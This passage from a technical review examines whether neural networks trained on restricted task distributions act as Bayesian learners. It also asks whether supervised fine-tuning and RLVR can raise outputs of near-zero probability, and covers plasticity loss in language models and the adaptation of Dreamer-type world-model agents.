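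Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already had some success on tasks outside them. With few examples, networks trained on a narrow cap also beat ordinary least squares (the standard regression method, which uses no prior) on tasks inside the cap.

The excluded region is smaller than the angles suggest. On a sphere in ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the surface, and a 135-degree cap covers more than 99%. But in three dimensions a 120-degree cap covers only 75%, and Goddard and colleagues still found the change at around 120 degrees. The change also stayed there when they used networks with two or three layers instead of ten.

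Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the cap's width and the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Networks with too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With more tasks, a network trained on a narrow cap could solve new tasks inside it, and one trained on a wide cap could solve them everywhere. A similar change occurred at 135 degrees when the network had to sort inputs into two classes, and at about 60 or 135 degrees when the tasks were small nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers drew the weights.

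### How well the training prior could have done

Suppose the cap extends to 120 degrees and the true task is at 175. With noise, no finite prompt rules out any task in the cap, so the posterior always exists. As examples accumulate, it concentrates on the allowed task nearest the truth, as Berk's theorem would suggest. That task is on the rim of the cap, 175 − 120 = 55 degrees away. The inputs are standard normal, so the excess error (the expected squared error beyond the noise) is the squared distance between the two tasks:

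|w − w′|² = 2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85.

Always answering zero would give an excess error of 1, so the examples have hardly helped. For a 135-degree cap, the nearest allowed task is 40 degrees away and the limit is about 0.47.

The Bayesian's estimate is an average of tasks, and an average of different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. The estimate must therefore lie in the cap's convex hull, which consists of the cap and all weighted averages of its points. Goddard and colleagues write that it must lie in the cap itself, which isn't quite right. An average of tasks around the rim of the 120-degree cap could come within about 0.5 of the true task, for an excess error of 0.25. With noise and enough examples, the posterior concentrates on one part of the rim, so the limit is still 0.85.

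The slip doesn't affect their conclusion. In the experiment with 480 networks, they counted a network as solving the far tasks only if its error was below 0.04, and no average of tasks in a 120-degree cap can achieve an error that low.

Without noise, ten examples normally determine all ten weights exactly. If the task is outside the cap, no allowed task fits the examples, so Bayes' rule is undefined and there is no Bayesian answer to compare with the network's. The training loss doesn't constrain the network's answer either. Success on such prompts is evidence about the architecture and the training procedure, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the network is Bayesian wherever Bayes' rule applies.

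The noisy experiment is a fairer test, because Bayes' rule gives an answer there and the network's answer is better. But training hardly discourages the network from departing from the training prior on these prompts. With the 135-degree cap, each example from a task at 175 degrees typically multiplies the odds of that task against the nearest allowed task by about 2.5. After 49 examples the factor is about 10²⁰, so training would almost never produce such a prompt by chance. Raventós and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, since their networks departed from the training prior where doing so increased their training loss.

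### The reply that the networks are still Bayesian

A defender of the Bayesian account can say that these networks do condition, but start from a wider prior than the one in their training data. This is a fair description of Raventós and colleagues' networks above the threshold, since a Bayesian with a normal prior would also use ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* defends this view, arguing that the useful question is under what assumptions a network is Bayesian.

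The reply is weaker if it allows any prior. One specific version is that the network stores its training tasks only approximately, so its prior is spread around each of them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor on new tasks, so approximate storage doesn't explain its success.

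A uniform prior over the whole sphere can't explain all the spherical cap results. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more also solved tasks whose weights had a length below 1, which that prior rules out. The prior would have to cover the inside of the sphere too. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would reproduce their results.

It is also unclear how much probability the wider prior gives to the excluded region, and tests with long prompts measure this poorly. In the noisy example with the 135-degree cap, a learner that gave the true task a prior of one in a million would need only about 15 extra examples. After 49 examples, a network that gave the far tasks almost no prior probability would perform much like one that had treated every task alike. If the prior is small but positive, the network should need more examples for tasks outside the cap than for tasks inside it,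 and the size of the delay would show how small the prior is.

Another test, which would work for any prior, is to extend a prompt with answers sampled from the network's own forecasts. A Bayesian's forecast for a fixed question can change after each sampled answer, but on average it must stay the same. A network whose forecasts drift in one direction on average isn't Bayesian under any prior. The networks in these experiments output a single number for each answer, so the test would need networks that output probabilities, like the coin-trained transformers of Aswadi and colleagues.

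### Why the switch occurs

The main explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but a network has to store every task to use it. Ridge regression is one rule for all tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, borrow a formula for a Bayesian choosing between regions of a network's weights. After n training samples, the Bayesian prefers the region with the lowest value of

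n × loss + λ × log n,

where λ measures complexity, roughly as the number of weights a solution really uses. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can win early and lose later.

Suppose the memorising solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 100. Ridge regression is then favoured until n reaches about 117,000. As the number of tasks grows, the two predictors become more alike on the training data, so the difference in loss shrinks. If it falls to 0.001, ridge regression is favoured until n reaches about 1.4 million.

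The trend in complexity partly fits this account. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimated λ of their trained networks rose with the number of tasks, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the networks started to behave like ridge regression early in training. But the estimates for the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that those networks may have memorised their tasks only approximately.

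*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the trade-off into numerical predictions. It models a network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The log odds of the memorising predictor's weight against the generalising one's are

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and C is its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They fitted three constants (α, γ and one that scales complexity) to some of the networks' forecasts and used them to predict the rest. In regression, the model accounted for about 97% of the variance in the networks' forecasts, and it did about as well on a problem of drawing balls from urns. It also captured the tendency of wider networks to memorise more, which fits Raventós and colleagues'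 finding that extra capacity can raise the threshold.

This is good evidence for the trade-off, since a model with three constants fits many training runs. But the complexity measure is rough. In three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the generalising predictor's code size by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the model only to prompts from the training tasks.

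This model also differs from a Bayesian with a wide prior because the weights it gives its two predictors depend on how the network trained, not on the prompt. Suppose the weights are equal in the one-number example, where the true value was 0.2. The average of the two estimates stays near 0.6 no matter how many examples the prompt contains. A Bayesian whose prior combined both predictors' priors would shift its weight to the normal prior, since neither 1 nor −1 fits the examples, and its estimate would approach 0.2. Researchers could test whether networks near the threshold behave like this model or like the Bayesian by giving them longer prompts from new tasks.

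Networks may switch when a narrower prior would reduce log loss too little to matter, but this explanation only partly fits the results for spherical caps. In ten dimensions, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole sphere gives a 120-degree cap 94% of its probability. Its total log loss on a prompt from the cap therefore exceeds that of a Bayesian who knows the cap by at most log₂(1/0.94), or about 0.09 bits. For a 15-degree cap, the limit is about 20 bits. These limits fit the general pattern, but the explanation also predicts that the threshold depends on the number of dimensions, since a 120-degree cap covers less of the sphere in three dimensions than in ten, and Goddard and colleagues found no such shift.

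In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a result about which tasks excluded from training a simplified transformer can learn. The transformer has one layer of linear attention. To make a forecast, it multiplies each example's input by its answer, averages the products, and multiplies that average by a fixed matrix. The training tasks come from two or more separate subspaces. For example, some tasks might use only the first input number and the others only the second.

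A task that uses both numbers then has zero probability density in the limit they study, but the trained network learns it perfectly as prompts get longer. This works because every such task is in the span of the training tasks, meaning it is a sum of multiples of them. If no training task used the third number, the network always ignores that number. For a task at an angle θ to the span, the network fails to learn a share sin²θ of the signal, which is a quarter at 30 degrees. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer transformer.

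The simplified network succeeds partly because its one fixed matrix can't select the subspace a task came from. The architecture therefore widens the prior to cover the whole span of the two subspaces, whereas a Bayesian with the training prior would identify the task's subspace and ignore the other.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains why transformers succeed on excluded tasks in general. But it can't explain the 120-degree threshold, because the tasks in a 15-degree cap already span all ten dimensions. The span seems to limit what a network can learn from the prompt, and some other factor determines how much of the span a real transformer learns.

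### Whether the ability fades

If the trade-off explanation is right, longer training should turn a generalising network into a memorising one. This does happen at moderate numbers of tasks. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, with inputs of eight numbers and somewhat less noise than Raventós and colleagues used. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first got better at new tasks, approaching ridge regression, and then got worse as they specialised in the training tasks. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and were still close to it when training ended.

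Carroll and colleagues' formula implies that even those networks should eventually switch to memorising, because the memorising predictor always has a slightly lower loss. They consider several possible reasons why the networks didn't, but reach no conclusion. Training may have been too short, the networks may have been too small to memorise so many tasks or may have lost their ability to change, or real training may differ from the Bayesian theory.

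Raventós and colleagues looked for a switch to the memorising predictor by training their smaller networks for two million steps. Above the threshold, the networks kept approaching ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes their claim that this would continue however long training went on. In its own runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks got closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster to the latter. The paper suggests that the networks would probably switch with enough training.

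This is a reasonable extrapolation, but their runs lasted only 100,000 steps, and the networks hadn't switched by then. The model also predicts that the time to a switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and that it may become infinite when the two predictors almost agree. Some networks trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) also stopped before fully adopting the memorising predictor. Reducing the learning rate over time brought them closer to it in only some runs.

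So a network can lose an ability to learn new tasks while its training loss keeps improving. It is unclear whether networks can also lose the ability to solve tasks outside a wide cap in this way. Goddard and colleagues trained their networks for 58,000 steps, by which time the loss had settled, and left how this ability develops to later work.

### Instructions that training never paired with the task

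In these experiments the excluded item was a task. An instruction can also have probability zero given the right task, as in the "revert" example. Under their assumption that a network's scores extend smoothly to unfamiliar instructions, Tong and colleagues prove that the error after N examples is at most

β × e^(−αN) + (the network's distance from the idealised predictor),

where α depends on how well each example separates the right task from its closest rival.

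For instance, if the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 2 to 1, the two tasks are about equally probable after ten examples. Repeating the instruction beside every example doesn't add to the penalty, because the copies count as one piece of evidence. But if each example has its own unfamiliar instruction, and each instruction favours the wrong task by 3 to 1, the right task becomes less probable with every example.

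The result depends mostly on the assumption. It replaces an exact zero with a positive number, which ordinary conditioning can then increase. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the training distribution can't determine what the scores for unfamiliar instructions should be.

A test of this idea on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model from Alibaba, used prompts containing up to 50 addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When every problem used × for addition, the model's probabilities for the digits of the right answer were unstable at first but settled as examples accumulated. When the symbol varied between ×, / and −, the probabilities stayed unstable. This matches the theory, but nobody outside Alibaba can check whether the training data ever used × for addition, so the instability may have come from a pairing that was rare in training rather than one with zero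 probability.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" fits only "largest city". In a test on matching countries with sports, Tong and colleagues compared eight examples that fitted several rules with eight that fitted only one. The second set raised accuracy from 20% to 60% for the large Qwen model and from 16% to 56% for a smaller one.

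### Building an excluded task from familiar steps

When a network carries out a task with zero prior probability as a series of familiar steps, the chance that its final answer is wrong is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step.

Tong and colleagues tested this with arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 16. They trained small transformers on only three tasks: x + 1, 2x and x − 3. Doing these in order gives 2(x + 1) − 3 = 2x − 1, which was never a training task. They then prompted the models for 2x − 1 in three ways, with different numbers of examples, some of which contained errors.

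| Method | Error with 1 example | Error with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Three familiar steps | 0.456 | 0.008 |
| Three steps, two of them unfamiliar | 0.877 | 0.898 |

Random guessing would be wrong 94% of the time, so the examples did not help the direct method. The plan with unfamiliar steps (x + 2, then 2x − 2, then x − 3) also leads to 2x − 1 and is just as long, but it failed, which shows that writing out intermediate results isn't enough. With the familiar plan, the sum of the step errors was close to the final error (0.074 versus 0.072 with four examples).

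The direct method may have failed because these networks had only three training tasks. Raventós and colleagues' networks also couldn't learn new tasks from the prompt when trained on so few. A network trained on many rules of this kind might well learn 2x − 1 directly, so the failure doesn't establish a general limit.

Tong and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on six-digit addition, then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. The model did better with a plan that reduced the problem to six-digit addition and other practised steps than when it answered directly. It did worse with a plan that still required unpractised additions than with no plan.

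In both experiments, the prompt supplied the plan, so the network did not have to find one. Tong and colleagues treat finding a suitable plan as a separate problem.

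## Can further training recover what a model almost never produces?

Further training changes a network's weights, so it may teach the network to do tasks that no prompt can get it to do. Developers of language models mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each one that passes an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem.

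Softmax gives every finite text a positive probability, so "zero" here means practically zero. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, how long further training takes to raise that probability depends heavily on the method.

### Three updates on a rare option

A softmax over several options gives option i, which has logit zᵢ, a probability pᵢ. Each training step adds η times a gradient to each logit, where η is the step size and the gradient is the rate at which the training objective improves as that logit rises.

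Supervised training on an observed output y increases log p_y, the natural log of the probability the model gives y. In terms of the logits z, this equals z_y − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …). As z_y rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of p_y, so the gradient is 1 − p_y, and a gradient step on the logits with learning rate η adds η(1 − p_y) to z_y. When p_y = 10⁻⁶, the gradient is 0.999999, close to its maximum of 1. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient is this large because of the logarithm. If training increased p_y directly, the gradient would be p_y(1 − p_y), or about one in a million.

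Now suppose the options are hypotheses in a mixture, with weights wᵢ that come from a softmax. The mixture gives the data x the probability Q(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …, and training lowers the loss, −log Q(x). Raising zᵢ increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Q(x) therefore changes at the rate wᵢμᵢ(x) − wᵢQ(x), and dividing by −Q(x) gives the gradient of the loss:

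wᵢ − wᵢμᵢ(x)/Q(x) = prior − posterior.

A training step changes a hypothesis's logit by η × (posterior − prior), where η is the learning rate. If the hypothesis that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 has a prior of 10⁻⁶, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair has the rest, one head raises the first hypothesis's posterior to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so its logit rises by only η × 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the prior is zero, the posterior is also zero and the logit doesn't change.

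Conditioning uses the same posterior but is far faster. It adds log μᵢ(x) to each logit, whatever the prior. A single head therefore widens the gap between the two logits by log 1.4, or about 0.34, while a gradient step widens it by less than a millionth.

In reward-based training, the objective is the expected reward, p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …. The same calculation gives the gradient

pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward).

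This standard identity appears in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). If the rare answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average reward is p and the gradient is p(1 − p), again about one in a million. The extra factor of p arises because the model must produce the answer to get any reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the factor from how often the model samples the answer. In the simplest version of the method, a success has the same effect as a supervised example.

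The table compares these methods when there are two options, the rare one starts at 10⁻⁶, and η is 0.1. In the two coin rows, the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that the coin is fair.

| Method | Average pull at the start | Steps until the rare option reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the rare output | about 1 | about 74 |
| Reward of 1 for the rare output | 10⁻⁶ | about 5 million |
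| Gradient training of a mixture, one toss per step | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million |
| Conditioning, one toss per step | does not depend on the prior | about 170 |

The rare output takes nearly all of the five million steps of reward training to reach a probability of 1%. It then takes only about 540 more steps to reach 50%, so the average reward would look flat for a long time and then jump suddenly.

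These calculations assume that each logit can change independently. A real network's weights affect all its outputs, so training on one problem can raise or lower the chance of success on another.

### When a strong pull does harm

Pushing a model strongly towards unlikely outputs is useful only if those outputs are worth copying. Li and colleagues compared training on log loss with training on the plain probability. The plain probability worked better on maths, where the base models already gave the training solutions a high average probability (0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). That model averaged 36.5% accuracy on five maths tests when trained on the plain probability, against 22.7% with log loss. Log loss did about as well as the plain probability once the researchers left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. They suggest that long worked solutions contain noise, and that a model that is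 already good at the subject does not benefit from copying every unlikely token.

The results reversed on puzzles made of large letters drawn with text characters, where log loss worked best. The base models had probably never seen such puzzles, and they gave the training answers an average probability of about 0.01. On medical questions, where the models had partial knowledge, the two methods were about equal.

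Some developers try to get both benefits by mixing a teacher's answers into reward-based training. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for this still multiply each token's update by p, the model's probability for that token, so the teacher's most surprising tokens, often the most informative, have little effect. Its method removes this factor by putting a floor under the probability, similar to how fixed share keeps a minimum weight on every predictor.

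### Reward training as a reweighting of the base model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model before reward training. The trained model π then maximises

expected reward − β × D(π‖base),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/base(y)) to be the same for every answer y, and rearranging gives

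π(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats this as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

If β is 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. If every other answer gets a reward of 0, an answer that starts at 10⁻⁵ rises to 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18, while one that starts at 10⁻⁶ rises to about 0.02. As under conditioning, an answer that starts at zero stays there, because the penalty for giving it any probability would be infinite.

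Some training recipes periodically reset the penalty to measure distance from the current model instead of the original one, so the multiplier can apply again. With β at 0.1, two rounds could raise an answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.05.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. It therefore preserves the ratios between the probabilities of different correct answers, and it can never lower the chance of getting at least one success in a given number of attempts. So if RLVR makes a model unable to solve problems it could solve before, the cause is some difference between real training and this idealized formula.

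### The chance of sampling a success

The formula describes where reward training would end up, but the model can only learn from answers it produces. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of producing a given output on each independent attempt, its chance of producing it at least once is 0.0016% in 16 attempts, 0.8% in 8,192 and 63% in a million. The model needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance.

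Training usually makes only a small number of attempts per problem. GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the rewards within the group. If all the answers in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers in a group and a success probability of p = 10⁻⁶ per answer, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success.

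By the same arithmetic, no finite number of failures can show that a model's chance of success is zero rather than very small. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence.

### What RLVR has added to released models

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to measure what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues compared eight RLVR models with the models they started from. They gave both models the same number of attempts at each question and recorded whether both, only one or neither succeeded. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in most maths comparisons, 1,024 to 16,384 on the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other subjects. A few comparisons used 256.

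One of the models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, has 1.5 billion weights and was trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. Of 3,404 questions, it and its base model both solved 2,388 and both failed on 793. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model did not, only 9 of them in maths, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

All eight models lost more questions than they gained, though the gap was sometimes tiny. One vision model gained three and lost four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

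The losses came with large improvements in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. For someone who wants one good answer, the improvement on a single attempt matters far more than the tie at 2,048. But that improvement is consistent with RLVR reweighting answers the base model could already give.

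On a counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On a task called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, by 49% to 35%.

Such large numbers of attempts are a reason for caution, because a model can eventually get some answers right by luck, especially on the AIME, a maths contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Luck explains much less on graph colouring, where a valid answer has to satisfy many constraints.

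The sampling settings could also have contributed to the losses. Wu and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability, which set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. If training makes a model more confident, a token it needs for some solution can fall outside the 95%, and the model will never produce that solution. Different settings might recover some of the 175 lost questions.

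Wu and colleagues also trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in two ways on the same set of problems. Supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions the model could solve in 256 attempts on all six maths tests, while DAPO, a form of RLVR, reduced that number on four. On the Minerva test, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%. But with 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning scored 67%, the base model 63% and DAPO 55%.

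This is what we'd expect from the gradients, since in supervised training they are largest for tokens the model gives low probability. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because supervised training also used worked solutions, while DAPO used only whether each answer was right.

Other studies that used far fewer attempts reached similar conclusions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved each problem within 64 attempts. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so the correct answers were not close to a practical zero before RLVR.

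*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their base models on physics and maths. Much of the apparent gain came from finishing answers before running out of tokens, or from being right more often on problems the base model could already solve. To measure new ability, Yang took the trained model's score on problems the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the base model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% still counted as new ability after Yang sampled more answers or read them.

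### Cases where reinforcement learning went further

ProRL's developers claimed in 2025 that long reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the evidence for this claim came from puzzles on which the base model did badly. Four of the eight people who wrote the ProRL paper also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so this isn't simply a disagreement between separate groups of researchers.

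Part of the original gain may have come from formatting. ProRL had learned the answer format from training on Reasoning Gym, whereas the base model often gave answers the automatic checker couldn't read. For their own comparison, Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats.

Sun and colleagues give a better example of a new ability. They adapted an old computer game into a programming language that no model could have seen before, and asked a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write programs that detect patterns of colours. The model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress, because a program had to pass every test to earn a reward and none did.

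The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This soon stopped helping, with the rate of complete successes still below 1%, but it gave the model a starting point for further training. When they switched back to rewarding only complete successes, the rate stayed there for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

The 12,800 failures don't rule out an average success rate of one in 5,000, but the true rate was probably much lower, because ordinary RLVR made 768 attempts at every training step and still stalled. A defender of the reweighting view would do better to argue that partial credit rewards programs the model already writes. Each improvement makes a slightly better program common enough to reward, until complete solutions are no longer rare. This doesn't have to raise any probability from exactly zero, but it produces an ability that nobody could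 have got out of the base model by sampling.

The sudden jump has a theoretical explanation beyond the factor of p. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks. Even after the model has mastered the short tasks, practice on them keeps improving the internal features that the long tasks need. The reward on the long tasks barely moves during this time, then rises quickly.

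Two studies raised pass@k by other means. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, uses a teacher's guidance on those problems and others just beyond them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran supervised and reward-based updates in parallel from the same weights and averaged the results. Among methods that used one example solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every stage of pretraining tested. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning alone could expand the range of problems a model could solve, but only when pretraining had given it enough ability to start from.

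### What separates the two sides

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have mostly studied models with different starting points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the effect of the starting point in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

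Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the studies of released models. The researchers also applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve. Pass@128 rose on those problems, and the improvement transferred to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved.

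Another experiment varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems in an unfamiliar context. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that context when the share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded when it was 1%, even on the hardest problems.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether a model needs to have produced complete solutions or whether knowing the separate steps is enough. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Three small models learned to carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem.

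Reinforcement learning alone didn't help two of the three models. For one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, training on 100 worked examples of combined operations raised the success rate from zero to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, the success rate was 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% after.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from zero to 48% without any worked examples. Qu checked the logs and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for training to work, so the success rate it needed in this experiment was below one in 10,000. A score of zero on a test set is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will ever get a reward in training.

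Successes may not be enough for a model to learn the right method if bad methods also earn rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong step sometimes leads to the right final answer. Training reinforces the correct step if the base model chooses it often enough, but otherwise it can reinforce the wrong step and get stuck there.

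RLVR that rewards only final answers seems mainly to reinforce successes that are rare but still occur during training. Methods that get further usually start by making success more frequent, through partial credit, easier problems or worked examples. Their results are strong evidence that the base model's pass@k is not a permanent ceiling, but weak evidence that rewards for final answers alone can raise a success rate that is practically zero.

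### Whether a long-trained network can still learn

All of this assumes that the network can still change. Researchers have known for more than two decades that a network can lose plasticity, meaning that long training leaves it slower to learn from new data. This differs from forgetting, where a network loses something it had already learned.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for this in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

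At first, practice on other languages made most of the larger models faster at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest and after the seventh for a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to the number of 5-billion-token blocks, T, that a model with P weights can train on before the decline begins:

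T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83.

A model with twice as many weights therefore starts to decline after about 1.8 times as many training tokens. With the unrounded exponent, the formula puts the start of the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but found no consistent problem in models with 7 billion.

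The changing languages weren't the only cause, because three of the smaller models also slowed down when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a steady mixture of all eight languages. The largest of the three did take longer to fall back to its starting level: 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages changed.

They conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the problem. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but the formula may not hold for much larger ones. Its estimate of about 80 trillion tokens for 100 billion weights is extrapolated from a model 300 times smaller, and some of the models they tested didn't fit the line well. The effect was also small enough that differences between languages often hid it. The models had become slower at learning Vietnamese but could still learn it.

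The cause of the decline is still unclear. In many of the models, the average weight grew, more units became nearly inactive, and some attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) began to spread their attention almost evenly or concentrate it on very few tokens. None of these changes consistently matched the decline. Possible remedies include stronger weight decay and resetting inactive units, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't test them.

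## Do learned world models recover when the environment changes?

An agent that learns its behaviour inside a world model depends on that model staying correct. If someone locks a door that used to open, the agent will keep heading for it until further training corrects the model. A changed environment therefore tests whether a network can come to expect something its past data excluded. The agent's behaviour complicates this test because it determines which new data the agent collects.

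### How a Dreamer-type agent learns

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer family. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the training cycle of the second version, DreamerV2. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, trains a world model on it, trains its behaviour on sequences the world model generates, and then acts in the real environment to collect more experience. When the buffer is full, the oldest entries are usually dropped first.

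The third version, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It has three networks:

- The world model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short code. From past codes and actions it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end.
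- The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.
- The actor chooses the actions.

The actor learns from imagined sequences about 15 steps long, in which the world model replaces the environment. In the real environment, the agent follows the actor and doesn't plan ahead. When the environment changes, the world model therefore has to learn the change before the actor can adapt to it by training on more imagined sequences.

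### A reward that changes in one place

In 2020 Harm van Seijen and colleagues designed Local Change Adaptation, a test of this process. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test and used it on DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and a zone around T1 that the agent can't leave once it enters.

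1. In the first phase, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts each episode at a random place and learns to head for T1 from nearly everywhere.
2. In the second phase, T1 pays only 1. The agent starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it sees the new reward but never revisits T2. Nothing tells it that a new phase has begun.
3. In the third phase, the rewards stay the same and the agent again starts anywhere.

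The researchers regularly pause learning and test the agent from starting points all over the environment. By the end of the second phase, the agent should head for T2 from everywhere outside the zone. To do this, it has to combine a new fact about T1 with what it already knew about T2.

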